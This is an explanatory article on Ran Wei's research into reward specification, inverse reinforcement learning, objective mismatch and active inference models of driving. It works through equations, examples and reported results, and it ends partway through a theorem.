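# Ran Wei on reward specification and alignment through active inference

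## Who Ran Wei is, and the ideas the work rests on

Ran Wei is a machine-learning researcher who studies how to specify an artificial agent's goals and how to infer people's goals from their behavior. Wei's work combines reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to score well on a numerical objective, with ideas from neuroscience about how brains handle uncertainty.

These questions matter for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. An agent that plans needs an objective. A designer can write one down but may leave out something important. A program can instead infer the objective from human behaviour, but behaviour depends on what people believe as well as what they want. Someone who drives very close to the car ahead may like small gaps, or may wrongly expect that car to speed up. If the driver has the wrong expectation but the program infers a preference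 for small gaps, it will aim for small gaps and drive too close.

Wei's early research was on human drivers. Safe-D, a US transport-safety research programme, lists Wei's doctoral dissertation at Texas A&M University, *Learning representations of cognitive dynamics and decision making in human drivers*, under June 2023 on its page for the project *Enhancing automated vehicle safety through testing with realistic driver models*. Wei then listed the VERSES research lab as an affiliation on papers from October 2023 and August 2024. VERSES (2025) describes its mission as turning insights about the human brain into machine intelligence, and its chief scientist is the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

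Wei appears to have worked at Waymo, the self-driving car company, since July 2025. The job and the date come from Humantic AI's profile *Ran Wei*, which is meant for salespeople and is not a strong source by itself. But *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) lists Wei, a co-author, under the same affiliation as Johan Engström, who was at Waymo when the two published together at a 2022 workshop. The move would also fit Wei's research. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a model of how people avoid crashes, developed with the Dutch university TU Delft, that uses the same neuroscience theory as Wei's dissertation-era papers.

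Wei also writes a blog, LatentObservations, with posts from June 2022 to 4 January 2026. Some are about training language models from human feedback. Wei explains in *Niche topics in ML and CogSci* that the name is a deliberate contradiction, because an observation is never latent in Bayesian statistics. A different Ran Wei, formerly at the University of York, works on model-based assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

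### A driver following another car

The basic ideas are easiest to see in the task that Wei's driver papers model, which is following another car on a highway by speeding up and slowing down.

A *reward function* scores states and actions, and the agent tries to maximise the total score over the long run. For a driver, it might score a comfortable gap to the car ahead highly and a collision very badly. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. A driver's policy might give gentle braking a high probability when the gap is closing slowly.

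Drivers cannot see whether the person ahead is about to brake, and they judge the distance to that car only roughly. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a decision problem of this kind, in which the agent receives observations but cannot see the true state. At each step the agent takes an action $a$, the hidden state changes from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and the agent receives an observation $o'$ with probability $P(o'\mid s')$. The *dynamics model*, $P(s'\mid s,a)$, describes how the state changes after each action. In Wei's papers this model is the driver's own, so it can differ from how traffic really behaves.

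Since the state is hidden, the driver acts on a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden state given everything seen and done so far. Bayes' rule updates it:

$$b_t(s_t)\;\propto\;P(o_t\mid s_t)\sum_{s_{t-1}}P(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,b_{t-1}(s_{t-1})$$

The sum on the right is a prediction, made by applying the dynamics model to the old belief. The factor in front of it then raises the probability of states likely to produce what the driver now sees. The belief captures everything in the history that matters for choosing well, so a policy can depend on the belief alone.

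*Inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In the driver papers, IRL also has to infer the dynamics model, because nobody recorded what the drivers expected. Wei later worked on a version of IRL that is robust to errors in that model.

*Active inference*, the theory that Friston developed, replaces the reward function with a *preference distribution*, written $\tilde P$, which expresses the agent's goals by giving preferred outcomes high probability. A driver's preference distribution would make a steady, moderate gap to the car ahead very probable and a crash almost impossible. The theory holds that perception and action both minimise free energy, which is roughly a measure of surprise. Perception changes beliefs to fit the observations, and action changes the world until the observations fit what the agent prefers.

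To plan, an active inference agent picks the actions with the lowest *expected free energy* (EFE). Schumann and colleagues split it into a pragmatic and an epistemic part, and for a single step the standard form of that split is

$$\mathrm{EFE}(b,a)\;=\;-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\log\tilde P(o')}_{\text{pragmatic value}}\;-\;\underbrace{\Big(H(o')-\mathbb{E}\,H(o'\mid s')\Big)}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

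Pragmatic value favours preferred observations and plays the role of reward. In the epistemic part, $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(o')$ is how uncertain the agent is about what it will observe next, and $\mathbb{E}\,H(o'\mid s')$ is how uncertain it would still be, on average, if it knew the hidden state. The difference is the information gain, the amount by which the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs, measured in nats. For example, if a driver thinks the car ahead is equally likely to be braking or not, and a glance at its brake lights would settle the matter, that glance has an epistemic value of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

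The driver papers group the terms differently. The sum of $-\mathbb{E}\log\tilde P(o')$ and $-H(o')$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts differ from those it prefers. Active inference researchers call this divergence *risk* and the remaining term, $\mathbb{E}\,H(o'\mid s')$, *ambiguity*. Wei's driver models use risk plus ambiguity, with preferences over hidden states instead of observations, and the negative EFE serves as the reward in an ordinary POMDP. In the 2024 paper, Wei examines how much an agent loses by planning with the EFE.

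### Learning from recorded driving

To fit such a model to data, the program infers the driver's observation model, dynamics model and preferences from recorded driving. It starts with a guess at all three and uses it to work out what the driver would have believed at each moment of a recording. It then solves for the policy that follows, calculates how probable that policy makes the driver's real actions, adjusts the guess and repeats. The policy is soft, meaning that better actions are more probable but none is certain, which leaves room for human inconsistency.

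In *World Model Learning from Demonstrations with Active Inference*, Wei, Garcia and colleagues (2023) first tried this on drone footage of 1,027 stretches of car following, averaging about 13 seconds, on a road with curves and merging lanes. The agents had to steer as well as accelerate. Their predictions of the drivers' accelerations were off by 0.11 to 0.14 m/s² on average. A behaviour-cloning network, a neural network that copies recorded actions without representing any beliefs or goals, had a smaller average error of 0.08 m/s². When the agents drove in simulation, they mostly stayed in lane and never hit the car ahead, but some drifted as much as 15 m out of the lane and did not steer back.

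How far the agents drifted depended heavily on their inputs. Agents given the distances to the left and right edges of the lane wandered noticeably more than agents whose inputs included the direction of a point on the lane's centre line 30 m ahead, a feature taken from a theory of how people steer. The two groups performed similarly on the prediction test, so that test alone would not have revealed the difference. The neural network was also sensitive to its inputs, and its error rose from 0.08 to 0.135 with the second set. Adding a training term that pushed the agents toward accurate predictions of their observations did not noticeably improve their driving. Wei and colleagues suggest that this is objective mismatch, the gap between training a dynamics model to predict well and needing it to choose good actions.

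A deeper difficulty is that a recording does not determine what the driver wanted, whichever inputs the model uses. In *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023) note that a driver who keeps a small gap may want small gaps or may believe the gap will soon widen, and the recording fits both explanations equally well. To address this, they assume that drivers have reasonably accurate models of traffic. Their fitting procedure therefore rewards accurate predictions of the observations as well as the actions (they tried weights of 0.2, 1 and 4 on the observations, and kept 1). The assumption is plausible for routine highway driving, but when a driver does misjudge traffic, the procedure may record the misjudgement as an unusual preference.

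The fullest test is in *Learning an Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* (Wei, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), which covers only acceleration and braking. The data are drone recordings of a 175 m stretch of highway in China, with 1,254 trajectories from dense lanes and 290 from sparser, faster ones. The team trained the models only on the dense traffic. They compared their model with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula common in traffic simulators that sets acceleration from a desired speed and a desired gap, and with two behaviour-cloning networks. One was a feedforward network that used only the current observation, and the other was a recurrent network that used the history. The team trained each model 15 times from different random starting points.

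| How the active inference model did | Against the Intelligent Driver Model | Against the feedforward network | Against the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next acceleration, dense lanes | Better | Better | Better |
| Predicting the next acceleration, sparse lanes | Better | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Staying near the human's path in simulation, dense lanes | Better | Worse | Better |
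| Staying near the human's path in simulation, sparse lanes | Better | Worse | Better |

The claim in the article's introduction that the active inference model outperformed the imitation-learning models is too strong, because the feedforward network followed human paths more closely in both kinds of traffic. The active inference model's consistent wins over the Intelligent Driver Model also need careful interpretation. Wei and colleagues note that the Intelligent Driver Model's poor performance may be specific to this dataset, and that its fitted maximum acceleration was well below the published value. It was also the only model that never hit the car ahead in dense traffic. The active inference model's collision rate in dense traffic varied widely between training runs, though its best runs stayed at or below 1%. No model crashed in sparse traffic.

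None of this tests epistemic value. To keep the computation manageable, the program plans as though the hidden state will become fully visible after the next step, which leaves little reason to gather information. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had not investigated epistemic behaviour, because car following was too simple a task for it.

### Reading the fitted model

The case for the active inference model therefore depends less on its accuracy than on how easily a person can interpret it. It has more parameters than the networks (7,670 against 4,125 and 6,465), but they divide into an observation model, a dynamics model and a preference distribution, which a researcher can plot separately. Wei and colleagues found that the preference distribution peaked at a gap of 18 m with no difference in speed between the cars. This agrees with an existing theory that drivers prefer the risk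 of a crash to be manageable and not growing. The hidden states represented short distances more finely than long ones, as one might expect if drivers pay more attention when the car ahead is near.

Schumann and colleagues extend the idea to a related driving model with continuous states and use the same quantities to model emotions. They define valence, how good or bad the driver feels, as the pragmatic value the driver now foresees minus the value foreseen a moment earlier. Arousal is uncertainty about whether a collision is coming. In one scenario, an oncoming car swerved into the driver's lane in half of the simulations. In the example they describe, valence fell and arousal rose until the driver had begun to evade. This pattern resembles what earlier studies report of people in similar situations, but no one measured the feelings of drivers in these particular scenarios.

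Separating preferences from beliefs is most useful when something goes wrong. Wei and colleagues replayed a rear-end collision and looked at the model's beliefs step by step. The model began to brake correctly, but as the car ahead got closer, its belief stopped changing and its choice of braking force became vague. The training recordings contained no crashes, so the model had never learned a hidden state that meant "about to hit". The fault lay in its beliefs about the road, while its preferences looked sound. A behaviour-cloning network that crashed in the same way couldn't be examined like this, because it doesn't separate the two.

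Wei and colleagues tested this diagnosis in the 2023 version of the study. They kept the learned preference distribution, using it as a reward function, but replaced the learned dynamics model with simple physics in which the car ahead holds its speed. The crashes disappeared in the scenarios they re-ran, although many more of the paths strayed far from the human ones. The result supports the diagnosis but doesn't quite prove it, because they also changed the planning method, shortening its horizon from three seconds to 0.6 seconds.

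In the earlier steering study, the division was less clean. Wei and colleagues found that the agents that had left the lane had dynamics models with almost no route from bad states back to good ones, so once off course they had no reason to correct. Expert drivers rarely leave their lane, so the recordings held few examples of anyone coming back. The researchers also found that the bad states scored badly mainly because the observation model was so uncertain there, and much less because the preference distribution ruled them out. Part of what the drivers wanted had ended up in the observation model, which was supposed to describe what they saw, and anyone who read only the preference distribution would have missed it. The later study added a penalty on large observation variances to discourage this.

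## Learning a reward and a model of the world together

The term objective mismatch, which Wei and colleagues applied to their steering agents, comes from *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020). In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a dynamics model from recorded experience and then plans with it. Training usually raises the probability that the model assigns to the recorded transitions, without using the reward. A model can therefore become more accurate and still lead the agent to choose worse actions.

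Suppose action A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, while action B always gives 5. A's average reward is 4, so B is the right choice. Now suppose two models are right about B but wrong about A. The first gives A a 0.55 probability of reward, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is 0.045 nats. The second gives A a probability of 0.1, with a divergence of 0.311 nats, so the usual training would select the first. But an agent that plans with the first model values A at 5.5 and picks it, which loses 1 per choice on average. An agent that plans with the second values A at 1 and correctly picks B. In this example, the agent chooses correctly whenever the model's probability for A is below 0.5.

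Lambert and colleagues looked for the same effect in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (1,000 trained models) and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run (2,400 models). More accurate models tended to earn more reward when they measured accuracy on expert trajectories, but there was no clear trend when they measured it on data from across the whole range of states. They also took a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without hurting its predictions. The reward fell to 98 and the predictions got slightly better. Because they searched for these changes deliberately, the result proves that such models exist but not that ordinary training finds them.

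### Four ways to train a model for decisions

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 46 papers that try to fix the mismatch and sorted the methods into four families. All the methods change the standard objective of maximising the average of $\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ over the recorded transitions, where $\hat P$ is the learned dynamics model.

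*Distribution correction* gives each recorded transition a weight $w$ and maximises the average of $w\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$. Transitions get more weight if they resemble what the current policy would do, or if they led to high returns. This helps a model of limited size fit the most important transitions well. But weighting by resemblance to the policy doesn't help in the example above, because the whole error concerns a single action.

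*Control as inference* treats success as something already observed and asks which actions and outcomes would have led to it. The model and the policy then share one objective. In a 2020 method called VMBPO it is

$$\max_{\hat P,\,\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t\left(R(s_t,a_t)+\log\frac{P_0(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}+\log\frac{P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\hat P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and $P_0$ is a default policy. The last term penalizes the agent for departing from the true dynamics $P$. The best model under this objective is optimistic and exaggerates the chance of reaching good states. In the example, the agent wrongly prefers A, which scores $\ln(0.4e^{10}+0.6)\approx 9.1$ against 5 for B. A successor, Mismatched No More, takes the logarithm of the reward. Its model assigns probability 1 to A's reward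 of 10, but the penalty for that exaggeration reduces A's score to $\ln 10 + \ln 0.4 = \ln 4$. B scores $\ln 5$, so the agent ranks the actions correctly even though its model is badly wrong.

*Value equivalence*, the most common family, asks only that the model predict the value of the next state, whatever else it gets wrong:

$$\min_{\hat P}\;\mathbb{E}\,\Big|V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s''\sim\hat P}V(s'')\Big|^2$$

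MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is an example of this approach. The objective still prefers the wrong model in the example, because 0.55 overstates A's value by only 1.5, while 0.1 understates it by 3. Robust control, the branch of the family that matters for Wei's own method, makes the model pessimistic where there are no data.

*Differentiable planning* puts the planner inside the training loop. Training adjusts the model so that the model's best policy scores well on an outside measure, such as return in the real environment. An estimate of 0.1 beats one of 0.55 on this measure because it earns 5 instead of 4. But any estimate below 0.5 would do equally well, which becomes a problem when the task changes. If B paid only 3, an agent using 0.1 would still pick B, although A would be the better choice.

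Wei and colleagues draw one principle from the four families: train both the model and the policy to maximise expected return in the real environment. They call this value optimization-equivalence. They acknowledge that many different models can lead to the same policy, so the true one may be impossible to identify, and that it's unclear how well a biased model will transfer to another task. An engineer also can't safely correct such a model piece by piece, because one error may be compensating for another. They recommend testing these agents with deliberately limited models and checking whether the agents overestimate their own returns. The survey assumes that the reward function is given and correct, and Wei and colleagues warn that a wrong reward is probably harder to find in agents of this kind.

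### Inferring what an expert wants and expects

In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is unknown too. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) start from a fixed set of recordings of an expert's states and actions, and the program cannot try anything out in the real environment. Unlike the drivers in the driver models, this expert sees the true state, but may be wrong about how it changes after each action. The expert's own model of these changes is called the *subjective dynamics*.

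Earlier methods of this type first fit a dynamics model to the recordings, then freeze it and learn a reward and a policy inside it. The policy tends to exploit the model's errors, so recent versions penalise it for entering states unlike those in the recordings, but someone has to design the penalty. Wei and colleagues estimate the reward and the dynamics together, reasoning that an expert's choices carry information about what the expert expects as well as what the expert wants.

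They assume a soft policy:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the value of an action, counting its reward now and the value of where the expert thinks it leads. $\hat P$ now stands for the expert's subjective dynamics. A prior then expresses how accurate the researcher thinks $\hat P$ is. It makes $\hat P$ more probable the better it predicts the recorded transitions, and a number $\kappa$ (λ in the paper) sets how much that counts. The program looks for the single most probable combination of reward and dynamics:

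$$\max_{R,\,\hat P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+\kappa\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\Big]$$

where $\hat\pi$ has to be the best policy for that $R$ and $\hat P$. The driver models used the same device when they rewarded accurate predictions of the observations.

The second term is only loosely a prior. A prior normally describes beliefs held before seeing the data, but this one is built from the recorded transitions. It also grows with the dataset, so collecting more data does not reduce its influence. The program keeps only the best combination, so it does not show how many others would have done almost as well.

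Solving the problem exactly would require finding the best policy again after every small change to the reward or the dynamics, so the algorithm instead runs two loops at different speeds. A fast inner loop keeps improving the policy inside the current dynamics model. A slower outer loop starts from states in the demonstrations and simulates what would follow from the expert's action and from the policy's action. It raises the reward along the expert's path and lowers it along the policy's. It also adjusts the dynamics so that the expert's actions lead to better states and the policy's to worse ones, while the accuracy term keeps the model close to the recorded transitions. This full version is called BM-IRL. A simpler version, RM-IRL, compares the simulated paths directly with the recorded ones and keeps only the part of the dynamics update that makes the policy's actions lead to worse states.

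### Why assuming an accurate expert makes the policy cautious

The paper's main finding is that a high $\kappa$ makes the learned policy robust where data are missing. Wei and colleagues show this by splitting the discounted log-probability of the expert's actions into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[R\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big]\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{P}V(s')\Big]$$

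The three parts are the total reward the expert collected, the value the learner expects from the starting state $s_0$ inside its own model, and the model's error about value on the recorded data. A high $\kappa$ forces the model to be accurate on those data, so the third part almost vanishes. To maximise the rest, the program has to raise the expert's reward and lower the value the learner expects. It can't lower that value by distorting the dynamics where there are data, but elsewhere the model is unconstrained, so the program can make it predict bad outcomes for unfamiliar actions.

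Suppose the expert never takes some third action in the recordings. A model trained only to predict might give that action a 90% chance of yielding a reward of 10, and a planner would then choose it. The joint method lowers that probability, so the policy stays close to what the expert did. This pessimism comes from the fitting, so it isn't evidence of what the expert really thought of the third action.

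The argument requires some limit on the reward function. If the reward could take any value for every state and action, the program could still predict a good outcome for the third action but give the action itself a very low reward. The policy would be just as cautious, but because of the reward rather than the dynamics. In their robot experiments, Wei and colleagues keep the reward between −10 and 10 and penalise large weights in the network that computes it.

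They also prove a bound on how far the learned policy's performance can be from the expert's in the real environment. It depends on the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit any state and action. If the learner goes somewhere the expert never goes, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, yet this is the situation robustness is meant to handle. The bound is also loose, so most of the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments. Even with the ratio at its minimum of 1 and the discount factor of 0.99 used in the robot experiments, the model's average error has to be below about 0.00005 nats before the bound improves on what the limits on the reward already imply.

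### Tests on a grid and on simulated robots

The smaller experiment uses a five-by-five grid in which an expert walks from the bottom left corner to the top right. The program had to infer the expert's target square from 100 recordings of 50 steps each. The correct answer puts all the probability on the top right corner.

| Method | Probability on the true goal |
|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.36 |
| Joint, κ = 0.001 | 0.21 |
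| Joint, κ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Joint, κ = 10 | 0.41 |

With the higher values of $\kappa$, most of the remaining probability went to neighbouring squares. The other two methods spread more of it further away, and their dynamics models allowed many more diagonal moves, which are illegal in the grid. The two-stage model's illegal moves pointed in random directions, while those of the joint model with the tiny $\kappa$ tended to point toward the goal. The theory predicts this kind of wishful thinking, since a model free to be inaccurate can explain the expert's actions by making them lead somewhere good. Results for 0.5 and 10 were almost the same, so the grid is better evidence against a very weak prior than for a very strong one.

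The larger experiment used three simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. For each robot, the program had ten expert trajectories for learning the reward and a separate set of transitions for learning the dynamics and the policy. Wei and colleagues tested three such sets of differing quality per robot, and ran each of the nine resulting settings with five random seeds. *Reward Compatibility* (2025), a theoretical treatment of IRL, also relies on a separate dataset, because expert recordings leave the dynamics unknown wherever the expert never goes.

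The baselines were behaviour cloning; ValueDICE, another imitation method; CLARE, which mixes expert and other data according to how familiar they look; and ML-IRL, a two-stage method with a penalty. Four of Wei's five co-authors on this paper had developed ML-IRL. Wei and colleagues plot the scores as bars without giving the numbers. By their count, their two algorithms did best in six of the nine settings and came very close in two more. ML-IRL was clearly best in the ninth, HalfCheetah with the "medium-replay" data, probably because those data cover little of what the expert does and the new method became too conservative. On Hopper, most of the methods scored about the same. BM-IRL beat the simpler RM-IRL in seven settings, but its training was less stable, with results that swung between near-optimal and mediocre.

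This is a good result, but the baseline scores come from the ML-IRL paper rather than fresh runs, and behaviour cloning and ValueDICE didn't use the additional transitions. The method avoids designing a penalty, but it still needs tuning. Wei and colleagues weighted accuracy 100 times as heavily as the adversarial part of the dynamics update, and found that too little weight on the adversarial part led to severe exploitation of the model's errors. More fundamentally, the "experts" were reinforcement learning policies trained in the same simulator, so they had no mistaken beliefs for the method to discover. Because the experiments scored only the learned policy's performance, they support the claim about robustness but don't test whether the method can infer beliefs.

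### When the expert is wrong

People have mistaken beliefs, and *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023), the workshop version of the paper, states that the agent's internal model may be inaccurate. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean explaining people's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to them. But different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same behaviour equally well, as with the driver who keeps a small gap.

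Suppose someone choosing between the earlier actions A and B picks A 62% of the time. Under the soft policy, A is then worth 5.5 to this person, 0.5 more than B. The person might care only about money and wrongly think that A pays with probability 0.55, or might know that the probability is 0.4 and get an extra 1.5 of enjoyment from gambling. Both explanations fit the choices equally well, however many choices one records. More generally, the paper's appendix proves that for any change $\Delta P$ in the dynamics, changing the reward by $-\gamma\,\Delta P\,V$ leaves the policy unchanged.

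The accuracy prior determines which of the tied explanations the program returns, but only by assuming that the expert knew how the world works. If A paid out in 40% of the recorded cases, the program infers that the person knew the odds and enjoys gambling. When the reward function is flexible enough to fit the choices under any beliefs, even a tiny $\kappa$ is enough to produce this result, because the program can make the dynamics more accurate without fitting the behaviour any worse. If the person was too optimistic, the program has mistaken an error about the odds for a liking for gambling. An assistant that combined this reward with the true odds would then gamble on the person's behalf, although the person would choose B if somebody explained the odds.

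Skalse and Abate (2024) argue more broadly in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the relationship between preferences and behaviour is too complex for any simple model to capture, so inferences based on such a model may be unsound. Wei and colleagues leave finding suitable priors for biased human demonstrators to future work.

More varied evidence would help more than a better prior. If A's prize rose to 20, the optimist would value A at 11 and the gambler would value it at 9.5, assuming the enjoyment stayed the same. Offering a certain 10 instead of B would then tell them apart. Wei and colleagues similarly note in the survey that training on several tasks narrows down the possible dynamics models. The robot experiments used one task at a time.

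### Later tools and rival methods

*Introducing CleanIL for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a March 2025 post on Wei's blog, presents CleanIL, a library of imitation and inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, each written in nearly a single file for readability. The post lists seven algorithms, including ML-IRL and the simpler, more stable RM-IRL from Wei's own paper. Its practical advice includes penalising steep gradients and handling the ends of episodes carefully, and a companion post covers further implementation tricks.

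The plans for the library address several gaps in the 2023 experiments. According to the announcement, most of these algorithms return a single reward function even when the data don't determine one, which can cause problems when someone uses the reward in a different environment. The plans include adding measures of uncertainty and testing whether a reward can train a new policy from scratch, in the same environment and in others. This is a harder test than scoring the policy learned alongside the reward. Other plans cover partially observable tasks and learning from comparisons, corrections and language as well as demonstrations.

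Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) describe the instability that also affected BM-IRL as a general drawback of adversarial IRL methods. They propose limiting the size of each policy update so that the reward and the policy improve steadily.

Some recent work avoids learning a dynamics model. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) argues that the amount of data needed to learn one grows exponentially with the number of state variables. This criticism is aimed at ML-IRL but applies equally to Wei's method. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also lists avoiding a dynamics model as a feature of modern IRL. Methods that do so are easier to scale, but they treat the recorded transitions as what the expert expected to happen. They therefore assume that the expert understood the world correctly, an assumption that researchers can weaken in Wei's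 method.

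## How much an agent should value information

An agent that can't see the true state has to decide how much effort to put into finding it out, even with the right reward and an accurate dynamics model. The standard answer in reinforcement learning is the *Bayes-optimal policy*, which earns the highest expected reward for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and accounts for future updates when it plans. An agent following this policy gathers information only when it expects to gain at least as much reward from the information as it gives up to get it. An active inference agent has a further reason to gather information, because the expected free energy (EFE) includes epistemic value. In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) asks how much reward an agent loses by planning with the EFE.

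### What a look is worth

Suppose an agent has to guess which of two equally likely states the world is in. The reward is 10 for a right guess and −10 for a wrong one, and the game ends after the guess. Before guessing, the agent may look up to twice. Each look has a reward of −1 and shows the right state 80% of the time. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

An immediate guess earns 0 on average. After one look, the agent guesses right 80% of the time, which earns an average of 6, or 5 after subtracting 1 for the look. A second look doesn't improve the guess. If it agrees with the first, the agent makes the guess it would have made anyway, and if it disagrees, the odds are even again. Looking twice therefore earns 4 on average, so the Bayes-optimal agent looks once and then guesses.

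The agent values looking only if it plans to use what it sees, which is called *closed-loop planning*. An *open-loop* planner assumes that no future observation will change its beliefs. It expects to guess right half the time whether or not it looks, so looking seems only to reduce its reward by 1. It therefore guesses at once and earns 0.

Wei builds on the decision theorist Ronald Howard, who in 1966 defined the value of information as the reward a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved. In the game, knowing the state for certain is worth 10. The first look is worth 6 before its cost, and the second is worth 0. For a series of decisions, Wei defines the value of information as the difference between the closed-loop and open-loop values of an action:

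$$Q(b,a)=R(b,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{o'}V(b'_{o'}),\qquad Q^{\text{open}}(b,a)=R(b,a)+\gamma\,V^{\text{open}}(\bar b')$$

Here $b'_{o'}$ is the belief after seeing $o'$, and $\bar b'$ is the prediction made without seeing it. Wei proves that the difference is never negative.

Epistemic value instead measures the expected change in belief. The second look gains about two-thirds as much information as the first (0.126 nats against 0.193) but is worth nothing. Wei proves that, for a single decision, an observation with information gain $IG$ is worth at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{2\,IG}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward. This limit is 6.2 for the first look, whose true value is 6, and 5.0 for the second, whose true value is 0. An observation with a small information gain therefore can't be worth much, though one with a large gain may also be worth little.

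### The EFE as a reward on beliefs

Active inference agents usually compare whole sequences of actions. Wei shows that the EFE of a sequence splits into one contribution per step, and that each contribution depends only on the current belief and action. Minimising the EFE is then the same as maximising a reward in a decision problem whose states are beliefs:

$$R^{\mathrm{EFE}}(b,a)=\mathbb{E}\log\tilde P(o')+IG(b,a),\qquad \bar b'(s')=\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

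The second equation is the open-loop prediction. The agent gets credit for the information in the next observation but doesn't plan to use it. Wei's main idea is that this credit can make up for not planning to use the information.

In Wei's definition of the EFE, the agent predicts the state at each future step separately. If it instead predicts whole sequences of states, planning with the EFE becomes the shortcut from the driver models, which gives the agent no reason to look for information.

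How much the credit counts depends on the reward weight $\lambda$. If the designer sets $\tilde P(o)\propto e^{\lambda R(o)}$, the agent in effect maximises

$$R(b,a)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,IG(b,a)$$

so each nat is worth $1/\lambda$ units of reward. (Like Wei's formula, this leaves out the constant that makes the preferences add up to one.)

In the game, an EFE agent that replans after every look expects the same payoff from guessing now as from guessing later. It therefore looks whenever the information gain exceeds $\lambda$ times the cost of the look. It takes the first look if $\lambda$ is below 0.193 and the second if $\lambda$ is below 0.126. It plays optimally only when $\lambda$ is between these two values, where a nat is worth between 5.2 and 7.9 units of reward. It earns 0 when $\lambda$ is above 0.193 and 4 when $\lambda$ is below 0.126.

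*Sophisticated inference*, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the information term but plans closed-loop. In the game, it has no upper limit on $\lambda$.

| Planner | Counts information as reward? | Plans on using what it sees? | Plays the game optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | No | No | Never |
| Standard EFE | Yes | No | If λ is between 0.126 and 0.193 |
| Sophisticated EFE | Yes | Yes | If λ is above 0.126 |
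| Bayes-optimal | No | Yes | Always |

### Why no single weight works everywhere

The range of good weights depends on the penalty for a look. If the penalty were 2, one look would still be worth taking, but the range would shift to between 0.063 and 0.096. An agent with $\lambda=0.15$, which plays the original game perfectly, would guess without looking and earn 0 instead of 4.

A standard EFE agent also ignores the stakes when it decides whether to look. If a guess won or lost only 1 instead of 10, looking would add 0.6 to the expected payoff from guessing but still subtract 1, so the agent should guess immediately. With $\lambda=0.15$ it would look anyway, because the payoff from guessing cancels out when it compares looking first with guessing immediately.

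Wei concludes that an EFE agent will follow the Bayes-optimal policy if $\lambda$ is suitable. For the standard version, a suitable $\lambda$ may not exist. Suppose the agent can also use one of its looks, at the same cost of 1, to see exactly how a coin landed, and the coin has no bearing on the payoff. That look gains 0.693 nats. Any $\lambda$ low enough to make the agent look at the useful state also makes it look at the coin, so it earns at most 4 instead of 5. A sophisticated agent avoids this problem if $\lambda$ is above 0.693, because it accounts for the real value of the useful look and doesn't need a bonus to take it.

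Another remedy, used in *Learning to Explore in POMDPs with Informational Rewards*, is to give a reinforcement learning agent a bonus only for information about the state that is relevant to its task. An agent crossing a city might learn to check the traffic before choosing a route, but it would get no bonus for information about the coin.

Wei warns that rewarding information gain can also distract an agent from its task. Ordinary reward makes certainty useful, but the information term is largest when the agent is unsure and vanishes once it knows the state. For example, an agent that rolls a six-sided die and looks at it gains $\ln 6$, or 1.79 nats, and it can gain the same amount again by rerolling the die. Wei points to an alternative from *active sensing*, a family of methods for tasks such as exploring an area. This alternative rewards an agent for being certain after an observation,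 so rerolling a die whose face the agent already knows brings no extra reward.

### What the theorem proves

To compare the EFE agent with the Bayes-optimal one, Wei extends the *performance-difference lemma*, a standard result that gives the exact loss from following one policy instead of another. Wei's version covers an agent that plans with both the wrong reward and the wrong dynamics. For an EFE agent with policy $\pi$, it becomes

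$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_*[A]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[IG]-\mathbb{E}_*[IG]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_*[D]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[D]\Big)$$

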